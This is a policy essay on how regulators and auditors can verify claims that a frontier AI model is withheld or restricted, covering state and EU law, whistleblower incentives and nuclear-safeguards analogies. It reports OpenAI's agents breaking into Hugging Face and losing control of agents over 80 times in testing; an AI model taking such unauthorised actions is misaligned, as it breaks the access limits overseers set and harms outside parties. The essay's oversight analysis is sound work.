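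Suppose the developer of model X says that only 40 organisations can use it, but its managers know that a 41st can too. If the developer had presented the restriction as a way to keep X from people who might build a biological weapon, the false claim would probably count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk. If it had restricted X to protect its profits, the ban on false statements might not apply. The state's case would be simplest if the developer's framework promised to restrict models like X, because the false claim would then be about compliance with the framework.

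The ban does much more to discourage lies than honest mistakes, because it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely denied outside access because it had not noticed an intruder would probably not violate it, unless its monitoring was so poor that the denial was unreasonable.

A developer might not have to report a break-in either. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but unauthorised access to the weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Stealing a withheld model's weights would not meet that part of the definition until the theft hurt someone. The intrusion into Mythos Preview in April 2026 would not have met it, because the intruders reportedly used the model where it was already running and no one is known to have been hurt.

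Fortune reported in February 2026 that, in an early dispute over the act, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group could make its accusation from outside the company because OpenAI had published its safety commitments and released the model. If OpenAI had withheld the model, the group would have had far less to compare with those commitments.

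### What a subpoena obtained

California's Attorney General can use other laws to demand records. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

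California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. These are one side's claims in an open case, but they suggest that even a legal demand for records can fail to produce complete ones.

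The investigation did produce new information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Several of the incidents involved experimental models, so the state learned about internal events that no customer would have seen. OpenAI also claimed, according to the complaint, that it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

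The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how securely it tested its models. If a court agrees, a developer could also be liable under these older laws for false assurances about a model it never released.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as a law under which companies are trusted to manage risks and government bodies can verify what they say. For claims about withheld models, the law's text relies more on trusting companies than on checking what they say. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

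### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Much of it copies SB 53, including the definition of deployment, the confidential summaries about internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter in several ways:

- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it has good reason to believe that one occurred.
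- If it wants to send summaries less often than every three months, a state office has to agree.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first.

The act sets up this office inside the Department of Financial Services, and large developers must pay for it. They must also register, listing their major owners and every name they do business under. These details could help an investigator trace subsidiaries that rent computers, but the registration doesn't have to list models. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in its registration.

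The New York office can write rules, which is the most useful difference. The act lets it consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could presumably ask for a quarterly list of every large model in internal use, with the number of employees who can open each one. A developer that left model X off the list would then be giving a false answer instead of just staying silent. But the list would still be only the developer's own statement, and the act gives the office no explicit power to inspect a developer's computers.

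The RAISE Act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If a developer trained X in Texas and only its staff in California used it, the office might have no authority over X.

Illinois has gone further, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, under an act signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the audits start on 1 January 2028. The auditors must have experience with the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts, and must assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state.

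An Illinois auditor will check compliance with the act, which may not involve checking every claim a developer makes about who uses a model. If the developer's safety framework restricts a model to certain users, the auditor would have a good reason to examine the access controls. If only a press release mentions the restriction, the auditor might never examine them. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, and there are few qualified auditors so far.

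### What the European Commission can ask for

The EU AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. Article 91 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider of a general-purpose model has complied. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

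A provider that refuses, or gives incorrect or misleading answers, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the limit would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Act allowed the Commission to use these powers from 2 August 2026.

Access to a model can show what it can do, but reveals little about who has been using it. To test the claim that only 40 organisations use X, the AI Office would do better to demand access records, contracts and invoices under Article 91. It could then use Article 92 to query X and compare its answers with those of the developer's public chatbot, to check whether the chatbot is secretly running X.

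A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements, and it covers access for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code requires "appropriate" access, information and time without explaining in practice what these are. They propose three levels:

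| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send questions and read answers | Minimal | A minor update or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible words | Substantial | A large increase in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A dramatic increase in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

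The difference matters because evaluators have often worked under tight limits. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Even AL3 is designed for measuring dangerous abilities, and full access to one model would not show whether the developer had hidden another. The information provided at higher levels could help more because it can include how the developer has deployed the model.

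EU law already gives auditors broader access in another industry. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, cite the Digital Services Act, which lets auditors of the largest online platforms see source code and all relevant data. Critics of compulsory AI assessments object that there are not yet enough evaluators or secure facilities. Tlaie and Farrell accept this but argue that waiting would let weaker practices become standard. They suggest starting with the most advanced models.

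### Does EU law cover a model that stays inside the company?

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models depend on the rules for companies that place such models on the EU market. This makes a claim of withholding awkward to test, because a developer that says it has never supplied a model to anyone can also argue that the Commission has no right to ask about that model.

The Act's text gives this argument some support. It defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and it exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A company that uses X only to do research could plausibly claim that it has not made X available on the market and that the exemption covers its work.

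However, recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts a developer's own model only if it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if its use does not affect people's rights. A company that relies on X to write the code behind its chatbot would have trouble meeting the first condition. The developer could reply that a recital helps to interpret the law but cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. Both readings are reasonable, but the Commission has a stronger practical case when customers depend on the model's work than when a few researchers are studying it.

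Regulators can more easily demand information about restricted models than about withheld ones. Supplying a model free of charge can still count as placing it on the market, so a developer does not avoid the rules by limiting access to a few customers. The EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos Preview until June 2026, and Anthropic would find it hard to argue that a model offered to European organisations was purely internal.

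The Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", or of it becoming clear that the model will. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to meet the threshold. These notices could give officials a list of powerful models before their release. But a developer that believes the Act does not cover X might not send a notice, and the Commission would need other evidence that X existed before it could challenge that belief.

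### The June 2026 restrictions

The US federal government acted more directly in June 2026, deciding for itself who could use certain models. Early that month, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for federal officials to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. O'Brien reported that participation was voluntary and that officials had not finished the framework by the end of the month.

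By then the government had gone beyond voluntary vetting. In mid-June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued its directive barring foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline. On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 stayed offline for the time being, even though Anthropic had presented it as the safer version.

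OpenAI announced the same day that only customers the administration had approved could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, but it was uncertain how people might combine the model with other tools. It called the arrangement temporary, expected to widen access within weeks, and said that government approval of customers should not become the "long-term default".

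Critics questioned both the evidence for the decisions and the procedure behind them. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and said he found no risks beyond those that other public models pose. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were choosing customers company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

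To check compliance, anyone could try the public service and confirm that it was down. But to confirm that no foreign employee of Anthropic was still running Mythos 5, an inspector would have needed the company's staff records and internal logs. After the restrictions were partly lifted, the inspector would also have needed the approved list and records from the cloud companies that carried the traffic. O'Brien describes negotiations between officials and executives, including a conversation between Lutnick and OpenAI's Sam Altman, but no audit or inspection.

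Federal officials probably had the legal means to check compliance. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department demand business records, issue subpoenas and inspect goods, and deliberate violations can lead to prison. If the June directive rested on this law, as its focus on foreign nationals suggests, the department had far more power to test Anthropic's compliance than California's Office of Emergency Services has under SB 53. Officials' legal power to check on Sol is less clear, because OpenAI restricted it at the administration's request. But they knew which customers they had approved and could at least have asked them how they used the model.

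### Voluntary access can stop

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' cooperation. It has typically tested leading models before their release, but in September 2026 it ran into an obstacle outside its control.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The report appeared two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Neither company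 had confirmed the account when the article appeared.

The institute could presumably still test the public versions, as any customer could, but it stood to lose testing time before release and perhaps access to versions without the public safeguards. It would be unable to test a withheld model at all, because there would be no public version. British officials would have to take the developer's word for what X could do and who was using it, or ask the US government.

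Friendly relations between a tester and a developer are an unreliable basis for verification, because a developer that wants to cooperate may still have to choose between two governments. A British law compelling access would help with a company's operations in Britain, but American companies keep most of their weights and records elsewhere.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered several companies to delete algorithms built with data they should not have collected or kept. These orders are a precedent for the strongest claim a developer can make about a withheld model, which is that it no longer exists.

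Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Under a 2021 settlement, it had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures and to send the FTC written confirmation, sworn under penalty of perjury. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

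The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Its 2023 settlement banned it from doing so for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Because copies and derivatives could survive outside the company's own computers, Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them and anything they had developed with them.

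Knowingly lying in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A company that breaks an FTC order also risks civil penalties, which in 2021 were roughly $43,000 per violation. FTC staff can later ask for more records and testimony. But the deletion provisions relied on the companies to confirm deletion themselves and did not require an outside expert to search their machines for surviving copies.

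Even inspection could not have proved that every copy was gone. The oath makes a particular person responsible for the answer and gives that person a good reason to ask the engineers about backups before signing. An executive who asks carefully but misses a copy has not committed perjury, so the oath protects much better against lying than against a forgotten disk.

A regulator could ask for the same kind of statement about a model that still exists. Each quarter, an executive would swear that nobody outside a named group had used the model, and list the records that staff had checked. SB 53 does not require developers to swear to their summaries of internal risk, and adding that requirement would burden them very little.

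## Would insiders report a false claim?

An executive who swears that only a named group has used a model can vouch only for what her staff told her, and other employees may know that the claim is false. If a small team secretly runs model X on 16 chips, the logs and invoices that a verifier sees may not show it, but the people who set it up would know and could report it.

Insiders have known important facts that their company left out of its answers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which House Democrats say two employees warned OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The warnings came months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that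 OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered questions from Congress about its security on 31 August. An outside audit may not uncover such omissions. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing reports that the company may have limited the independent audit of the break-in.

### What silence is worth

Suppose *k* people know that a claim is false, and each of them has a probability *q* of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody reports it is

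(1 − *q*)^*k*.

The table uses *q* = 2%. Its last column assumes that the verifier initially saw a 10% chance that the claim was false, and that nobody would report a true claim as false.

| People who would know | Chance that all stay silent | Chance that the claim is false, after a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 9% |
| 50 | 36% | 4% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.2% |

Insiders' silence is strong evidence for a developer's claim if 200 people would know it was false, but almost no evidence if only five would. If a popular chatbot secretly sent its hardest questions to the supposedly withheld model, engineers in several departments would probably know. A private copy for a few executives might involve only five people.

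The 2% is an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. In a 2016 *PLOS ONE* paper on conspiracies, the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed secrets to estimate a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 200 people would almost certainly keep quiet for a year. But for one of the three, a surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency, Grimes counted about 30,000 staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about it, so the rate among those who knew must have been higher. Using only exposed secrets biases the estimate in the other direction, because it leaves out the secrets that people kept.

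### When colleagues influence each other

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. They have the same managers, hear the same warnings from lawyers and often own shares in the same company.

Suppose that in half of all companies nobody would ever report a false claim, and in the other half each person who knew would have a 4% chance of reporting it. The average is still 2%. But the chance that all 200 people would stay silent about a false claim is now 50%, up from 2%, and a silent year only reduces the verifier's suspicion from 10% to about 5%. Adding more people would barely help. The verifier would learn more by finding out which kind of company it is, for instance by asking what happened to the last few employees who raised a concern.

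People may also assume that somebody else will speak up. If each person's chance of reporting were inversely proportional to group size, falling from 2% in a group of five to 0.05% in a group of 200, the chance that nobody reports would be about 90% in both groups. A report might encourage others to come forward, but only after one person has made it.

A developer that wants to hide something can involve only a few people, chosen for their loyalty. It could also tell them that the work is secret for security reasons and that lawyers have approved it. If five people know, each would have to be about 45% likely to report to bring the chance that all five stay silent down to 5%.

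Other employees might see only part of the evidence. A technician might notice that some servers are busy, and an accountant might see an unusual invoice, without either knowing that the company had told a regulator that X was switched off. A precise public claim would help, because if the developer announces that only one named team uses X, any employee who sees another team using it knows the claim is false. The verifier could also ask everyone with access to the computing clusters to sign a yearly statement that they know of no other use, so that anyone hiding such use would have to lie rather than just stay silent.

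### Which reports the law protects

People who might speak up also have to think about their jobs and savings. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection. Most American whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law.

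A false statement about who uses a model is often legal too, so an employee who exposes one may not be protected.

| Protection | Whom staff can tell | Would it cover a false claim about who uses X? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | The Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers | Yes, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk or the developer's own safety framework |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | The company, national authorities or EU bodies; the public in some cases | Only if the false claim breaks the AI Act |
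| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Congress, the Justice Department, or managers, among others | Probably, if outsiders could get the model; less clear for secret internal use |
| Company policies | Mostly the company itself | Usually, if the claim is part of a company policy |

SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who maintains the computing cluster may be the person most likely to notice a secret copy of X, but the act might not cover her. California's general whistleblower law would cover her, but only if she reasonably believed that the company had broken a law.

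SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has violated the act itself, for instance by breaking its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues leave out this second protection when they criticise the act for covering only catastrophes.

The EU's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. The EU directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It also requires an employer who punishes someone after a report to prove there was another reason. This helps because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and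 accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

Giving the European Commission a false answer breaks the AI Act, but issuing a false press release about X doesn't in itself. An engineer in San Francisco could use the EU's whistleblowing tool but might struggle to enforce the EU's whistleblower directive against an American employer.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would go further than SB 53 in some ways. It covers "AI security vulnerabilities", which include lapses that could let somebody acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. An employee who reported the weakness that let outsiders use Mythos Preview would have a good argument for protection. The bill also covers "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. A company that retaliated might have to reinstate the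 employee and pay her double her lost wages.

Six senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve both versions.

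Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the original bill could leave out both evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. Leaving out those employees would matter for X, because a false claim about access may violate SB 53 without violating any federal law. The defence amendment adds contractors, which might help some evaluators.

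OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 promised staff a way to report breaches of it anonymously to a company officer. SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

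Internal reporting channels can correct honest mistakes quickly, but a verifier learns nothing from them unless she can see the reports. She should ask the company for a list of every report about X and what it did about each one.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. None of them says they were exposing a false claim about a model, but the dismissals may affect what other employees are willing to tell outside evaluators.

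CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, which had investigated the break-in with METR.

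The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, each give a different explanation:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR during the investigation. He says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still developing them.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says that senior people knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
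- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes.

Korbak also said that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

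OpenAI gave few details of its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on sensitive information while doing work the company asked for, especially if the rule is new or unclear. An employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a secret use of X can't see the evidence either, but she knows that people who dealt with outside safety organisations lost their jobs. She may keep quiet as a result, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

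Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or narrow evaluators' access. OpenAI has not ended that work, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. Apollo complained in December about the scope of its own assessment, but nothing public connects that dispute to the dismissals. The effect on private conversations is harder to observe, because evaluators don't know what people have decided not to tell them.

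Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups. The researchers themselves asked only that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

Such rules would fill a gap in SB 53, which protects reports to officials and managers but doesn't mention outside evaluators like METR. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, which would help the auditor but not necessarily the employee who talks to her. An agreement between a developer and an evaluator could list the subjects that staff may discuss with the evaluator, including who uses each model, and forbid the developer from punishing them for doing so. The evaluator could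 then be more reassured if no employee reported a problem.

### How frauds come to light

Whistleblower programmes and interviews are among the few checks that Scher and Thiergart expect to work for many claims, including those about models and chip production. They also note that both have strong precedent. Much of the best evidence comes from financial fraud, and it supports a more cautious version of their view.

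The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases for its 2024 report on workplace fraud. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and about half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits uncovered 14% and external audits 3%. Most of these cases, however, involved people stealing from their employer. An employee who reports that the company itself is lying usually lacks the company support that someone reporting a thief would have.

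Corporate fraud is a closer comparison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2010 study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds by large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17% of them, more than either auditors or the securities regulator. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result. The same economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected.

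Financial rewards seem to encourage insiders to report fraud. The False Claims Act lets Americans sue companies that defraud the government and, if they win, keep part of the money recovered. Such cases are common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds in the 2010 study, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though other differences between health care and those industries may contribute to it.

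The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, also pays for information. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Between the programme's start in 2011 and September 2024, the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. In 2022, it reported that cases based on successful tips had led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties and repayments.

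Totals like these show that the programme has exposed serious wrongdoing, but not how much it has missed. An AI developer's employee could use the programme only if the false claim broke securities law, for instance if the company had falsely told investors that a valuable model was secure.

### Bounties for hidden computing

The proposal for the highest assurance level, AAL-4, includes rewards for insiders who disclose hidden computing. Rewards work well for chips because an inspector can count them. If somebody reports that a subsidiary keeps 1,000 undeclared chips at a particular address, the verifier may be able to confirm it in a day.

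A share of the fines would often be too small a reward. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, far less than the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. A fixed bounty, held by someone other than the developer, might work better. A company with $3 billion worth of chips could set aside $10 million, about 0.3% of the chips' value, and get it back if nobody found a violation.

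The health care figures give a rough idea of what a bounty might achieve. If it tripled each person's chance of reporting, from 2% to 6%, the chance that 50 people would all stay silent would fall from 36% to 5%. For five people, it would fall only from 90% to 73%. A bounty would therefore help more to expose large secret projects, which compute accounting can also help to find, than to expose a private copy of X on 16 chips. That copy might be running on declared chips, so the reward should cover unauthorised use of X as well as undeclared hardware.

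Paying for reports of violations could also encourage employees to create violations. An engineer can't easily buy 1,000 chips in the company's name, but one with access to X could run it without permission and arrange for a friend to report it. Others might wait for a small violation to grow before reporting it. The SEC can reduce a whistleblower's award for taking part in the wrongdoing or delaying the report without good reason, and can increase it for using the company's internal reporting channels. An AI bounty would need similar rules.

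The SEC reported in 2017 that about 83% of the employees who had won awards had first raised the problem internally or had understood that their managers already knew. This is fairly reassuring for any developers who worry that employees would go straight to the bounty fund without telling their managers.

### False reports and trade secrets

Some reports will be wrong. If a developer's claim about X is true, but each of 200 employees has a 0.1% chance of mistakenly reporting a violation during the year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. If the verifier initially thought a violation was 10% likely, and 200 people would have known about a real one, a report should raise her estimate to about 38%. She would then have good reason to investigate, but not enough evidence to accuse the developer publicly.

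Investigating also takes time. The SEC received 24,980 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 47 people that year, mostly for older tips. Many of the other tips may have been honest or even correct, but the SEC still had to sort through them.

The other main drawback is that trade secrets can leak. OpenAI had some reason to fear this, since police had also arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Leaks can harm safety work too. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of a press report about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say the report undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

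The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of a false claim that breaks no law.

A report about X can be useful without revealing many secrets. An employee could say which team used the model, on which cluster and on what date, and a verifier with access to the company's records could look there for the remaining evidence. Attaching the team's code would reveal much more to anyone who intercepted the message and add little proof that X had been running.

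## What does arms control teach?

Nuclear inspectors have checked governments' declarations since 1970. They face much the same problem as someone checking a claim about model X, because a state may say its dangerous material is locked away but leave some of it undeclared. Their most developed method is a kind of bookkeeping.

### Weighing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, divides nuclear plants into areas and compares what each area should contain with what it does contain. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*:

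opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Take a plant that recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 60 kg, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 65 kg. It should have 70 kg left, so 5 kg is unaccounted for.

The gap may have an innocent explanation, because the plutonium is in liquids and powders that stick to pipes, and no instrument measures them perfectly. The IAEA expects a typical error of about 1% at this kind of plant, or 8 kg here, so a gap of 5 kg is unremarkable. But the agency also thinks 8 kg might be enough to make a bomb. If inspectors investigate only gaps above 13 kg, they will have a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has been stolen, and they will notice the theft of 8 kg only 26% of the time. A theft would have to be about 26 kg, enough for three bombs, for them to have a 95% chance of noticing it.

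At a plant a tenth the size, the error would be a tenth as large and the same theft would be obvious. At a large plant, inspectors can add up the gaps over several years. If somebody steals 8 kg every year for ten years, 80 kg will be missing, while independent measurement errors will typically add up to only about 25 kg. This doesn't work if the errors all point the same way, for example because a scale is badly calibrated. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals to detect anyone moving material between counts.

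A cheating state can borrow material from one plant to hide a shortage at another during an inspection. To prevent this, inspectors sometimes check several plants at almost the same time. An auditor counting AI chips should do the same, or a developer could move a few servers between buildings so that they are counted twice.

Compute accounting applies the same subtraction to chip time, and the nuclear rules suggest how to treat both the chips and their time. For items that inspectors can count one by one, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the gap to be zero and investigates any other result. Chips can be counted this way, but chip time is more like plutonium in pipes, because measuring it always involves some error. The smallest expected error for any type of nuclear plant is 0.2%, at uranium enrichment plants. A single copy of X running on 16 of a developer's 100,000 chips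 would use 0.016% of the developer's computing, less than a twelfth of that error.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared stock. After the Gulf War, they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site they had already been visiting.

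Iraq's declaration could be correct about everything in it and still leave out the weapons programme, so measuring the declared material more accurately would not have helped. The IAEA had always had the right to check all the nuclear material in a country like Iraq, but it lacked good ways to find anything undeclared. In 1993 it began a programme to improve its checks that declarations were complete, which led to a model agreement, the *Additional Protocol*, in 1997. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from an American national laboratory, also credits the agency's experiences in South Africa and North Korea with prompting the change.

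States that accept the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, some nuclear waste, the buildings on each nuclear site and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and take swabs. This makes it harder to hide a programme because the state has to keep many more statements consistent with each other. The developer of a withheld model could similarly declare what a hidden copy would need, such as the developer's chip purchases, cloud rentals, subsidiaries and storage systems, as well as the servers that officially run the model.

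AI has no good equivalent of the swabs that nuclear inspectors take. Enriching uranium releases tiny particles that can survive a thorough cleaning, so inspectors may find them years later. Running a model uses electricity and produces heat, but an inspector who arrives the next day will find no evidence of either unless a meter recorded it.

If the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material in a state that has adopted the Additional Protocol, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency calls this credible assurance and says absolute assurance is impossible. States can also choose not to adopt the protocol.

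The IAEA also has the power to carry out "special inspections" but hardly ever uses it. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts only two minor exceptions in about 50 years, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that the agency has in practice lost the right by not exercising it. The agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which both sides can call voluntary.

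Iraq also shows how much work proving a negative can take. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, writes that by 2003 the IAEA had a large standing team and could thoroughly document that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. One of Kelley's lessons is that others may refuse to accept even a successful disarmament. A developer could pass a very thorough audit and still fail to convince a rival government that had already made up its mind.

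### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's programme

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then secretly took them apart before letting inspectors in. In 1991 it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that did not mention the weapons. South Africa did not have to reveal its past weapons work, so the list could be complete without describing what the material had been for. A developer's list of models could likewise be complete without saying how employees had used them.

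A team sent to check South Africa's list of its nuclear material reported in 1992 that it had found no evidence that the list was incomplete, although its calculations for two enrichment plants showed discrepancies. Inspectors reportedly suspected a weapons programme, partly because the country held so much weapons-grade uranium metal. President F. W. de Klerk confirmed the programme in March 1993.

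The inspectors then had to establish that no bomb or bomb material was left. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how they did it:

1. They examined many thousands of operating records from the plant that had made the weapons-grade uranium, including records of shutdowns and chemical losses, and worked out how much it could have produced. This was consistent with the declared stock.
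2. They audited transfers between the state's atomic energy corporation and its weapons maker, and concluded that all the weapons-grade uranium had come back.
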